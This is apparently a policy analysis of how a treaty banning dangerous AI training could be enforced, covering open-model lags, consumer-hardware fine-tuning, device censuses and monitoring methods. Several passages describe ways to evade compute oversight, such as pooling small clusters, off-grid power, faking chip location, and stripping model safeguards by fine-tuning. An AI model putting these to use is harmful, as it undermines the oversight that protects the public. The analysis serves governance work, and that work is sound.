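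The best open models of any size are closer to the frontier. The same Epoch AI analysis found that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, puts the gap on this index at roughly three to seven months since the release of DeepSeek-R1. It cautions that such comparisons use simple standard set-ups, without the software tools that developers train their models to use. For cyberattack skills, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

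The four-month figure matters more for small companies and universities than for households, because a top open model's weights take up a terabyte, enough to fill more than forty 24 GB gaming GPUs. A household has to wait for a smaller model of similar ability.

So far, those smaller models have mostly come from companies such as Alibaba, Microsoft and Google, which train them on data-centre hardware. Their small size only makes them cheaper to run. The consumer lag therefore applies to a world where large developers train freely and publish some of their models. A ban that stopped this training would also cut off much of the supply of stronger small models. But if someone had already released a dangerous model, the ban would also have to prevent people from distilling it into smaller ones.

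One copy of a model may not be enough to do serious harm. Automated research, for example, might need thousands of copies working at once. Barnett notes that if dangerous results require a lot of inference, they may be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. Monitoring those clusters would not prevent harm that needs only one good answer, such as a workable design for a weapon.

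### Adapting

Adaptation on consumer hardware has been possible for several years. In March 2024, the software developer Willison (2024) described a method for fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on an ordinary desktop computer with two gaming GPUs. The weights alone would take up 140 gigabytes at full precision, but a technique called QLoRA reduces this to 35 gigabytes by quantisation, which stores them at lower precision. Weights at such low precision normally cannot be trained, because the corrections are too small to register, so QLoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. A second technique splits the model between the two GPUs, which have 24 gigabytes of memory each.

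The compute needed depends on how much new text the model learns from. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels, takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. Two gaming GPUs could do that in about six hours at the speed assumed earlier, though the memory-saving techniques would slow them down. The draft treaty would permit this training, because its limit on post-training is 10^23 FLOP, about 24,000 times more.

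Larger modifications are beyond a gaming PC but within reach of the clusters that the draft leaves unregistered. One gaming GPU would take about 32 years to reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, but an unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s could reach it in secret in 73 days. The same cluster would need two years to exceed the limit on training from scratch, so the limit on unregistered hardware protects the post-training rule much less than the training rule.

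The largest models are harder to fine-tune on sixteen H100s because of memory. The chips have about 1.3 terabytes in total, just enough to hold the weights of a top open model. Standard full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model would need around 16 terabytes, so an evader would have to use a memory-saving method such as QLoRA or choose a smaller model.

Fine-tuning can add ability as well as change behaviour. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B that it had trained further on outputs from its own reasoning model. DeepSeek's version scored 62% on the graduate-level science questions in Epoch AI's data, against 47% for Alibaba's. This shows that a small model can acquire much of a larger one's skill after the small model has been released. It doesn't show that fine-tuning could take an open model beyond the frontier, because the stronger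 model already existed.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards a developer built into a model. A government deciding whether an open model is dangerous therefore has to consider what people could turn it into, as Barnett's definition requires.

### How little compute might be enough?

The human brain is the main evidence that a dangerous system might need very little compute. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate the answer. One method counts the signals that pass between brain cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 connections, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Taking all the methods together, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of one H100, is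 enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software.

Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is for running a brain-like system. Multiplying it by the time a person spends learning gives a crude estimate for training. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so the total is about 10^24 FLOP, which is also the draft treaty's cap on training. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, the cap might therefore permit human-level AI, and sixteen unregistered H100s could train it in two years. But nobody has software that learns this efficiently, and Carlsmith warns that it may be very hard to create.

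Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects the requirement to be lower still. He believes today's language models will never reach superintelligence, and researchers will eventually find a different kind of algorithm, similar to the brain's. He guesses that human-level AI at human speed would then need about one consumer gaming GPU, even for training from scratch. At the speed assumed earlier, such a GPU would take more than 300 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so his guess requires an algorithm that learns with far less compute than the crude estimate allows.

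Byrnes cites the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as proof that such an algorithm exists. He thinks the cortex is a fairly uniform learning system that starts out knowing almost nothing, and that its design must be simple enough to fit in the human genome. One objection is that a method this valuable would have attracted enough effort for someone to find it already. Byrnes replies that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, arrived long after they became possible, and that mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize.

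A more technical objection is that a gaming GPU is poorly suited to imitating a brain. It reaches its rated speed only on dense blocks of numbers, whereas each brain cell connects to only a small fraction of the others. Storing 10^14 connections at one byte each would also take 100 terabytes of memory, more than 4,000 gaming GPUs hold. People who favour a low estimate answer that many connections may hold the same information, which software could store once. Nobody understands the brain well enough to say how much memory that would save.

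A much higher estimate appears in a reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2023), which refers to 10^35 FLOP as the requirement for human-level AI, a hundred billion times the draft's cap. If the requirement fell steadily from that level, it would fit the gaming GPU's 90-day budget after about 30 years at threefold a year or 8 years at sixtyfold. Those timelines deserve little confidence, because the rate of progress would have to stay the same while the requirement fell by fourteen orders of magnitude. Kembery warns that unknown ceilings may stop small models from improving long before then.

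Existing models provide some evidence for a higher compute requirement. In late 2025, MIRI judged that the frontier models of the time weren't yet dangerous in the sense its treaty addresses, although the largest had probably taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Training a dangerous model with 2025 methods would therefore probably have taken more than that. This is only weak evidence about the methods of 2030, and MIRI thought it plausible that AI could carry out frontier AI research within a couple of years.

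For planning over the next few years, the evidence for a high compute requirement deserves more weight, because it comes from methods people already use, while the evidence for a low one comes from the brain, which nobody knows how to copy. The training table is therefore a reasonable guide to how long a ban could remain effective over that period. The brain argument matters more for a ban meant to last decades. If Byrnes is right, the dates in the table would stop applying once someone published a brain-like algorithm. He expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could then train a superintelligence, and thinks that monitoring the giant data centres would help only marginally.

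## How many devices, owners and sites lie above each threshold?

Roughly a hundred organisations own AI data centres with the capacity of 10,000 H100s or more, while around two billion people own a phone that can run a small language model. A ban that follows a dangerous capability down to smaller machines has to cover the owners in between. Nobody appears to have published a census of them, so the table below combines several partial sources. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covers the largest sites, using satellite images and permits. Quarterly sales of graphics cards come from Peddie (2026), *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*. A monthly hardware survey by Steam, an online shop for PC games, shows how many of its users have a given amount of memory.

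| Tier | Devices | Owners | Sites | Main source and date | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10,000 H100e | 28 million H100e | 100 | 550 | Epoch AI, September 2026 | 175 to 1,500 sites |
| Clusters of 16 to 10,000 H100e | 3 million H100e | 20,000 | 30,000 | Assumed share of the same total | 8,000 to 130,000 sites |
| Data-centre chips in smaller groups | 0.6 million H100e | 80,000 | 100,000 | Assumed share of the same total | 30,000 to 300,000 sites |
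| Gaming GPUs and workstations with 24 GB or more | 8 million | 7 million | 7 million | Peddie, mid-2026; Steam, April to November 2026 | 4 to 13 million devices |
| Computers with 16 GB usable for AI | 200 million | 150 million | 150 million | Peddie, early 2026; Steam, November 2026 | 100 to 500 million devices |
| Recent phones | 2 billion | nearly 2 billion | no fixed site | Round assumptions | 1 to 3 billion devices |

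Only the first row is based on a count of real sites. The second and third depend on guesses about how the remaining chips are divided, and could be wrong by a factor of three or four in either direction.

### Data centres and clusters

Epoch AI's database covered 99 data centre sites in late November 2026. It counts buildings as one site if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, and share an owner or operator. The largest site by computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100e. Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft own the next four, and the five sites together have about 4.9 million H100e.

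Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites in its database in September 2026 held 44% of the world's AI compute. Those sites had a total of 13.9 million H100e on 1 September, three times as much as a year earlier, according to a copy of the site-level data by Globaia (2026). The world total was therefore about 32 million H100e.

That total is uncertain because it depends on the database's coverage, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts at 46% in December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. If the same interval held in September, the world total would be 18 to 46 million H100e. The bottom of that range is too low, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Sales figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in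 either direction, covers only five chip designers and does not subtract retired chips.

The database probably misses a much larger share of sites than of computing power. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts. At the average efficiency of the sites it covers, 100 megawatts supports about 105,000 H100e, roughly ten times this tier's floor of 10,000. If 12% of the world's AI compute is in smaller clusters and the missing large sites average 30,000 H100e, there are nearly 480 missing sites, for a total of about 550. The total would be about 175 if the missing sites were as large as the known ones, and about 1,500 if they were all barely above 10,000 H100e.

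Ownership is more concentrated than the number of sites implies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If that share still holds, and these companies own few small clusters, all other large owners have about 5.5 million H100e between them. That is enough for 110 owners with 50,000 each, or 550 with the minimum of 10,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not show how many there are, because it assigns a significant minority of chips to unnamed "Other" customers.

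Often one organisation owns the chips and another uses them. At one site in New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius owns the chips and Microsoft is the likely user. In Atlanta, xAI's cluster shares a building with other tenants. A regulator who visited every site in the database would therefore still need contracts and customer records to learn who was using the chips.

No comparable database covers clusters just above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, which is no longer maintained, lists more than 500 clusters, but each needed at least 1% of the performance of the largest one operating when it opened. With Colossus 2 as the largest, that rule would exclude anything below 14,750 H100e. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* estimates that the list included only 20% to 37% of Nvidia's H100s and 12% of its older A100s.

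The table's estimate of 30,000 clusters assumes that together they hold a tenth of the world's AI compute and average 100 H100e each. If the share were between 5% and 20%, and the average size between 50 and 200 H100e, the number would be between 8,000 and about 130,000. Some universities and companies own several clusters, so the table assumes 20,000 owners.

Newer chips also make it easier to exceed the limit. Globaia's copy lists 12,750 of Nvidia's B300 chips as 32,239 H100e, or about 2.5 each, so seven B300s exceed 16 H100e. The draft therefore covers a single standard server of eight B300s but exempts two eight-chip H100 servers. The number of registrable clusters will grow as owners replace old servers, even if nobody builds a new computer room.

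Sites below 16 H100e are laboratories, hospitals and small companies with isolated servers or single cards. If these sites hold 2% of the world's AI compute and average about 6 H100e each, there are about 100,000 of them. Customs records or Nvidia's sales records might give a better figure, but neither would show where a card went after its first sale.

### Gaming GPUs

For consumer hardware, the usual way to estimate the number of devices is:

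devices above a cut = yearly shipments × average years in use × share above the cut

Peddie counts 12.5 million graphics cards shipped in the second quarter of 2026, 10% more than in the first, which suggests about 48 million a year. If cards stay in use for about four years, about 190 million are in use now. This is roughly consistent with Peddie's forecast that the number in use will decline slowly to 193 million in 2030. The calculation below uses 200 million.

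The share with at least 24 GB of memory is much less certain. TweakTown's *Half of all PC gamers now have GPUs with more than 8GB* (2026) puts it at 6.19% in April, tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) at 5.43% in July, and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) at 2.32% in November. The April figure includes cards with more than 24 GB, but the later ones may not. For 200 million cards, these shares give 4.6 to 12.4 million devices.

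Most of November's fall can't be real. The share dropped by 3.08 percentage points in a month, which would mean that more than half the owners of 24 GB cards stopped using them within weeks. A change in how the survey records memory is a more likely explanation. IT之家 attributes the wider shift in memory sizes to the rapid spread of new mainstream cards, but owners wouldn't replace 24 GB cards with 8 GB ones in such numbers. Earlier in the year, PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam Hardware Survey findings* (2026) reported that Valve, which runs Steam, had fixed an error that misreported the memory of some cards. For computers with several graphics processors, Valve had also begun to record the one with the most memory. In July, when 16 GB first became the most common size, HotHardware's *Steam gaming standard shifts* had already suggested that a quirk in the survey may be responsible,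 since cheaper cards with less memory dominated its list of models.

The mix of people who answer can also distort the results. *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%* (Khan, 2026) reported in February that the card's share had risen from 2.87% to 9.42% in a month. By November it was back at 3.68%. People often attribute such jumps to a sudden change in the number of Chinese-speaking participants, but the headline of *November Steam Survey* (Schroth, 2026) rules this out as the reason for the card's lead that month. It can't explain the change in memory either, because the share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese fell by only 0.08 percentage points.

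Steam also surveys only its own users, who play games, so it misses workstations in design studios and research laboratories, which often have large graphics cards. Its percentages include laptops and computers with no separate graphics card, whereas Peddie's total counts only cards. Both problems make the estimate too low, but keen gamers probably buy better cards than other owners do, which pushes it up. A middle estimate of 8 million devices, with a range of 4 to 13 million, is about as precise as these data allow.

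### Ordinary computers and phones

A computer with 16 GB of memory can't give all of it to an AI model, because the operating system and other programs need some. The fifth row of the table therefore counts computers with about 32 GB in total, or at least 16 GB on a graphics card. Many of these computers would run a model slowly because they would run it from ordinary PC memory. In November, 37% of the computers in Steam's survey had 32 GB.

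*Q1'26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports that 57.6 million PC processors shipped in the first quarter, or about 230 million a year. At an average life of five years per PC, about 1.15 billion are in use. If ordinary PC owners are half as likely as Steam users to have 32 GB of memory, slightly more than 200 million PCs have that much. Steam's figures for July and November suggest that only about 40 to 60 million have a graphics card with 16 GB, where a model would run quickly.

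These totals depend heavily on how long each device is assumed to stay in use. Peddie forecasts that 3 billion PC graphics processors, including those built into a computer's main processor, will be in use by 2029. *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y* (Peddie, 2026) reports shipments of 75.5 million a quarter in mid-2026. At that rate, the forecast implies that each processor stays in use for about ten years. The forecast for graphics cards implies about four years. A government would have to decide whether an old PC in a cupboard counts as in use, because its owner could still plug it in.

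Macs are hard to count from these sources. A Mac's main processor and graphics processor share one pool of memory, so it can give a model more memory than most gaming cards have. But macOS accounts for only 2.25% of Steam's survey, and Apple reports more than two billion active devices without saying how many are Macs or how much memory those Macs have.

Phone makers sell roughly 1.2 billion smartphones a year. If phones last three years and half of those in use have enough memory for a model with 4 billion parameters, about 1.8 billion phones are above that threshold. Nearly every one has a different owner, and none stays at a fixed site.

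High memory prices have not yet reduced the number of capable machines. Sales of separate graphics processors were 14.1% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, despite a memory shortage, according to TechSpot's *Discrete GPU shipments surged 12.2%* (2026). Peddie suspects that people bought high-end cards early to avoid further price rises. Shipments of desktop processors fell by 33% over the same year, so fewer people were buying whole new PCs. If that continues, the number of computers with plenty of memory will grow more slowly, but people will keep their old ones for longer. One quarter's graphics card sales equal about 6% of the cards already in use, so even a severe shortage would take years to shrink this tier.

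### How much of an H100 is a home computer?

Comparing consumer hardware with data centres requires converting its speed into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion for the RTX 5090 gaming GPU, but that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and assumes that the chip can skip half of the work. Dropping that assumption halves the figure, and converting to 8-bit arithmetic halves it again, to 838 trillion, or 0.42 H100e. The same steps give 0.12 H100e for the cheaper RTX 5070.

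How many devices lie above a threshold depends on the type of arithmetic used to measure their speed. Training usually multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32 bits, which Nvidia's gaming cards do at half their normal rate. By that measure, the RTX 5090 counts as 0.21 H100e. In the plain 32-bit arithmetic that games use, its rated speed is higher than an H100's. A legal limit on speed would have to specify the precision, or owners could choose whichever measure put their cards below the limit.

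These figures help explain two very different comparisons in the debate over a ban. MIRI gives a factor of three to ten for most consumer PC hardware, while the online appendix to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a factor of tens to thousands for a standard computer.

MIRI's figure fits current gaming GPUs, because an H100 is about 2.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090 at 8 bits and 8 times as fast as an RTX 5070. The figure does not apply to most PCs, since Peddie expects only 12% to contain a separate graphics processor over the next five years. The book's appendix compares the H100 with a consumer computer's central processor (CPU), which is poorly suited to AI. That exaggerates the gap for many laptops, which do most of their AI work on built-in graphics processors. MIRI's comparison is the better guide to when a falling threshold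 first reaches households, but the appendix is more accurate on how much further it would have to fall to include an ordinary office PC.

The conversion also affects what counts as a cluster. At 0.12 H100e each, about 130 PCs with an RTX 5070 add up to 16 H100e. If a rule counted all the chips at one site by raw speed, a large gaming café or university computer room could need registration. The estimate of 30,000 clusters leaves such places out because nobody seems to have counted them.

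### Speed and memory pick out different machines

A limit on speed and a limit on memory can cover almost opposite sets of devices. A rule covering everything above 0.1 H100e would include the RTX 5090, a gaming GPU with 32 GB of memory. It would leave out Apple's Mac Studio desktop with an M4 Max chip, which is available with 128 GB but is worth only about 0.01 to 0.02 H100e, a rough estimate because Apple publishes no comparable speed figure. A rule covering everything above 64 GB would include the 128 GB Mac and leave out the RTX 5090.

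A speed limit suits a ban on training, and a memory limit suits a ban on running existing models. The gaming GPU would train a small model at least ten times faster than the Mac, but only the Mac has enough memory to hold a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter.

Whether the limit is set by memory or by computing power also changes the number of owners above it. In Steam's November survey, the RTX 5070 alone had a larger share than all 24 GB cards together (3.68% against 2.32%). A 24 GB limit would exempt the RTX 5070, which has 12 GB, but a limit of 0.1 H100e would not. Data-centre chips also rank differently on the two measures. The H20 has more memory than the H100, but Globaia's copy counts 213,211 of Nvidia's H20 chips at an Alibaba site in China as 31,885 H100e, or 0.15 each.

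### Where the number of owners jumps

The next table adds up the owners above each threshold. For consumer devices, it uses the speeds assumed in the previous section, from a tenth of an H100 for a gaming GPU down to a thousandth for a phone. No survey sorts home computers by AI speed, so the owner counts at these levels are based on the memory limits in the census.

| Threshold | Owners above it | Increase per tenfold fall in the threshold |
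|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 100 | |
| 16 H100e | 20,000 | 7 times |
| 1 H100e | 100,000 | 4 times |
| 0.1 H100e | 7 million | 70 times |
| 0.01 H100e | 150 million | 20 times |
| 0.001 H100e | 2 billion | 13 times |

Over the whole range, each tenfold fall in the threshold multiplies the number of owners by about eleven on average, but the increase is very uneven. From 10,000 H100e down to one, the new owners are mostly organisations, because an H100 costs around $30,000 and few people have one at home. Between 1 and 0.1 H100e, the threshold falls low enough to include a consumer product sold in shops for about $3,000 or less, and the number of owners rises about seventyfold.

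This jump remains even if the census has large errors. If organisations with data-centre chips are several times more common than the table assumes, and 24 GB gaming GPUs only half as common, the number of owners still rises about tenfold. If the errors run the other way, it rises about four hundredfold. A speed limit would probably produce a larger jump than the table shows, because it would include cards like the RTX 5070 that a 24 GB memory limit leaves out.

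Eight million gaming GPUs at 0.1 to 0.4 H100e each add up to between 0.8 and 3.2 million H100e, at most a tenth of what data centres hold. A government that extended its rules from data-centre chips to these cards would oversee perhaps a tenth more computing power but seventy times as many owners. If the compute a dangerous model needs falls steadily at the rates estimated earlier, the threshold would drop from data-centre chips to gaming cards in 7 to 25 months.

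## What would a ban have to monitor at each scale of hardware?

As the threshold falls, a government has to watch more owners and change how it enforces a ban. Satellites can pick out the largest data centres, but an observer on the street can't tell whether a gaming PC is running a game or training a model.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. The paper compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they concentrate on the chips already under monitoring.

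For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten look for an enforcement breakdown point, the scale of hardware below which a measure no longer works. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because chips are harder to find at smaller sites, which look like ordinary buildings. Inspectors can watch known chips one by one and, as a last resort, cut the power to the building. New chips come from so few factories that governments could halt production. The analysis covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether people could use consumer GPUs and CPUs to break an agreement.

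### Large data centres

Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which has to leave the building as heat. The chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but cooling them usually takes cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Heavy cooling equipment on a small building is therefore suspicious. The table summarises what Koopmanschap and Barten expect each method to reveal if the owner isn't hiding anything.

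| Method | 10,000 H100e (10 MW) | 1,000 H100e (1 MW) | 100 H100e (0.1 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | Air-cooled chillers, like those of hospitals and hotels | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| Aircraft and drones | The same signs in more detail | The same signs in more detail | Nothing distinctive |
| Electricity records | One of 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines | One of at most 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals and cold stores | One of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of ordinary businesses |
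| Permits, sales records and staff | Many traces | Fewer traces | Fewest traces |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the breakdown point at roughly 10,000 H100e, mainly because of the satellite evidence. Even at that size, electricity records alone can't identify an AI site, but they help narrow the list of possible sites.

The figure of 10,000 H100e rests on a single test. Joshua Clymer built software to find data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that level. Those four drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real detection limit could be nearer 3,000 H100e. Intelligence agencies may also do better than public research, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge.

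Even a satellite detection threshold of 3,000 H100e would be far too high for the draft treaty. A site too small for satellites to recognise could still finish a banned training run, because at MIRI's rate 1,000 H100s reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

Owners can also make a site harder to find deliberately, for example by generating electricity on site so that they don't appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e. Chip records roughly limit how large such sites could be. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That gap is plausible, because Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between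 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Who can do the monitoring also depends on scale. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access from the country under suspicion, those that need its approval, and those that need rules on the hardware itself. Satellite monitoring needs no approval, so the United States and China could each use it to check the other's largest sites. For smaller sites, each would depend much more on the other's cooperation or on informants.

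After locating a data centre, inspectors still have to find out what it is computing. The draft treaty would give them continuous access to the site. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to check the declarations. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than inference. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

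Software can help to distinguish AI training from other work, using signs such as power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95% accuracy for this method in cooperative data centres. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

This tier has a manageable number of sites, with about 550 data centres above 10,000 H100e by the previous section's estimate. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras.

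### Registered clusters

As cluster size falls from 10,000 to 16 H100e, the authorities would have to rely more on documents and informants. Under the draft treaty, each government would collect declarations from owners and submit a register of the location, type and number of chips, updated at least every 90 days. Governments would have to announce any movement of chips 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and then repair them. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would move into larger monitored buildings, and their owners would use them remotely.

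Finding owners who don't declare their hardware is harder. National authorities would compare the declarations with the sales records of chip and server makers, and interview technicians who build and maintain data centres. They could also pose as buyers on the black market, protect whistleblowers, and pay people to hand in chips. Scher and colleagues rate each measure at six scales of hardware. The table lists the measures they consider very useful to a country policing its own territory, with their deadline for registering clusters of each size.

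| Cluster size | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registration deadline | Measures rated very useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 3 hours | Day 1 | Declarations, sales tracking, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Day 10 | Declarations, sales tracking, inspections, interviews |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | Day 100 | Declarations, inspections, interviews, payment for chips, stings, black-market monitoring |
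| 16 H100e | 2 years | Year 2 | Declarations, payment for chips, stings, black-market monitoring |
| 1 H100e | 32 years | Never | None |

These ratings are the drafters' untested judgements, but the pattern is credible. Inspections drop to "somewhat useful" at 16 H100e because inspectors need an address before they can confirm a suspicion. Sales records drop to the same level at 100 H100e. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers only somewhat useful to domestic authorities at every size, but very useful to foreign governments, which have few other ways to learn about a secret state project. Whistleblowers probably help least with the smallest clusters, which one or two people could run without telling anyone.

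For clusters of 10,000 H100e or smaller, the deadlines closely follow the training times, so the authorities would register a cluster at about the time it could first complete a banned run. The draft's deadlines are inconsistent, since its main text gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100e, while its appendix allows two years for the smallest. The 120-day limit would be much safer, but Scher and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can find small clusters quickly. They are unsure whether authorities could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

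Better algorithms would shorten this schedule. If the compute needed fell tenfold, the authorities would have to find the smallest clusters ten times faster, and they have the fewest good tools at that scale.

MIRI acknowledges this weakness, writing in its explanation of the thresholds that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". It accepts that higher limits would be easier to police, but gives this little weight because a limit set too high could be catastrophic. Still, Scher and colleagues say they chose 16 partly because lower limits would be even less feasible to monitor, and they leave open a later reduction to 8.

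A legal limit chosen by putting safety first is reasonable but not necessarily enforceable. Universities and established companies would mostly register their clusters because the law required it. A group that deliberately broke the law with twenty or thirty H100s would have a fair chance of avoiding detection.

### Pooled clusters

Developers can pool small clusters in different places for a single training run. This weakens any measure that depends on finding one large building, because every site may be below 10,000 H100e, the smallest single site that satellites can reliably find, even if the total is far above it. That figure is therefore a poor guide to how much hidden computing power a determined group could assemble.

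*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on both the memory and the computing power of unregistered clusters. Most of these measures don't depend on the hardware being in one large building. Accountants can look for one organisation that pays for equipment at many addresses, and chip records can show that several small buyers are connected. A memory limit would also cover slow chips that can hold large models.

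The draft treaty's definition of a cluster covers pooled chips. The draft also forbids owners from splitting up or rotating their chips to avoid registration, and restricts research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. These rules make pooling illegal, but inspectors still need evidence that separate sites are working together.

Cloud providers can supply some of that evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for them to verify their customers' identities, add up the chip-hours each customer uses, and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. A customer could divide the work among several providers, so the providers would have to share their records. Those records would not cover chips that owners keep on their own premises.

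Restricting the supply of chips helps regardless of where they end up. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that training spread across many sites is harder to detect and shut down, but that export controls remain effective because a developer still has to obtain the chips. Supply restrictions work best against people who don't have enough chips yet.

### Single workstations

A workstation with one or two powerful chips needs no special building, cooling or staff, so the authorities would have to record the chips when someone buys them or have the chips transmit data about their use.

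At this scale, the draft treaty asks governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above 1 H100e. The RTX 5090 gaming GPU counts as 0.42 H100e, so a shop could sell one without any check. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip above 1 H100e, but left this out partly because they expect few such chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters. That may be optimistic, because by the previous section's rough estimate, groups too small to register contain 0.6 million H100e, enough for more than 37,000 clusters of 16 H100e each.

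Under a licensing system, the seller would check the buyer's identity and record the chip's serial number, and owners would have to report resales. Officials could then notice someone buying many chips in small batches. They would miss unreported second-hand sales and the millions of cards already in people's homes, and they would not know what owners did with licensed chips.

Chips could report their location by answering signals from several servers, with the delays showing roughly where each chip is. MIRI warns that current chips aren't secure enough for this, because a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the location. Some existing AI chips could get a tracking function through a software update, but owners can refuse updates. Scher and colleagues suggest combining tracking with essential security fixes, so that owners who refuse one would also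 miss the other.

A more ambitious idea is to have the chip count its own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs:

- Thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip would each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Each circuit is physically exposed, but an attacker would have to disable a great many.
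- A separate security processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, would check everything that goes in and out. It is easier to protect, but one successful attack would defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
- The H100 already has counters that record its operations. Using them would be cheapest, but they exist for debugging, and someone with access to the chip's built-in software can reach them.

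On-chip metering has no working prototype suitable for governance. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. If the compute needed for a fixed capability fell threefold a year, the lowest of the main rates given earlier, it would fall about 420-fold in 5.5 years. Chips with metering might therefore arrive after the threshold had moved below the hardware they were designed for.

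Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that governments can monitor new AI chips by tracking each one from the factory to a monitored building, and they expect governments to halt production if tracking fails. That confidence doesn't extend to gaming hardware. Gaming cards go to shops and private homes, and a halt would stop the supply of an ordinary consumer product.

### Ordinary devices

Licensing laptops and phones would mean licensing nearly everyone. For now, MIRI considers most CPUs and consumer GPUs too weak to need monitoring, but it expects governments to widen the definition of AI hardware as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it worked. A government that tried would have to check the devices or control the software.

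The operating system could check the device. Microsoft, Apple or Google would have to add a program that looked for forbidden model files, or for patterns of computation typical of AI, and reported what it found. The owner could avoid being reported by keeping the machine offline or installing a different operating system. A forbidden model would also be hard to recognise after fine-tuning or quantisation, because both change the file.

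False alarms would be a serious problem at this scale. Suppose a detector wrongly flagged 5% of compliant data centres and computers. That would mean about 28 false alarms among the 550 largest data centres, few enough for inspectors to visit every site, but 10 million among the roughly 200 million computers with 16 GB usable for AI. Patterns of banned and permitted use would also be harder to tell apart than in a data centre, since many phones and PCs use small AI models to improve photographs or game graphics.

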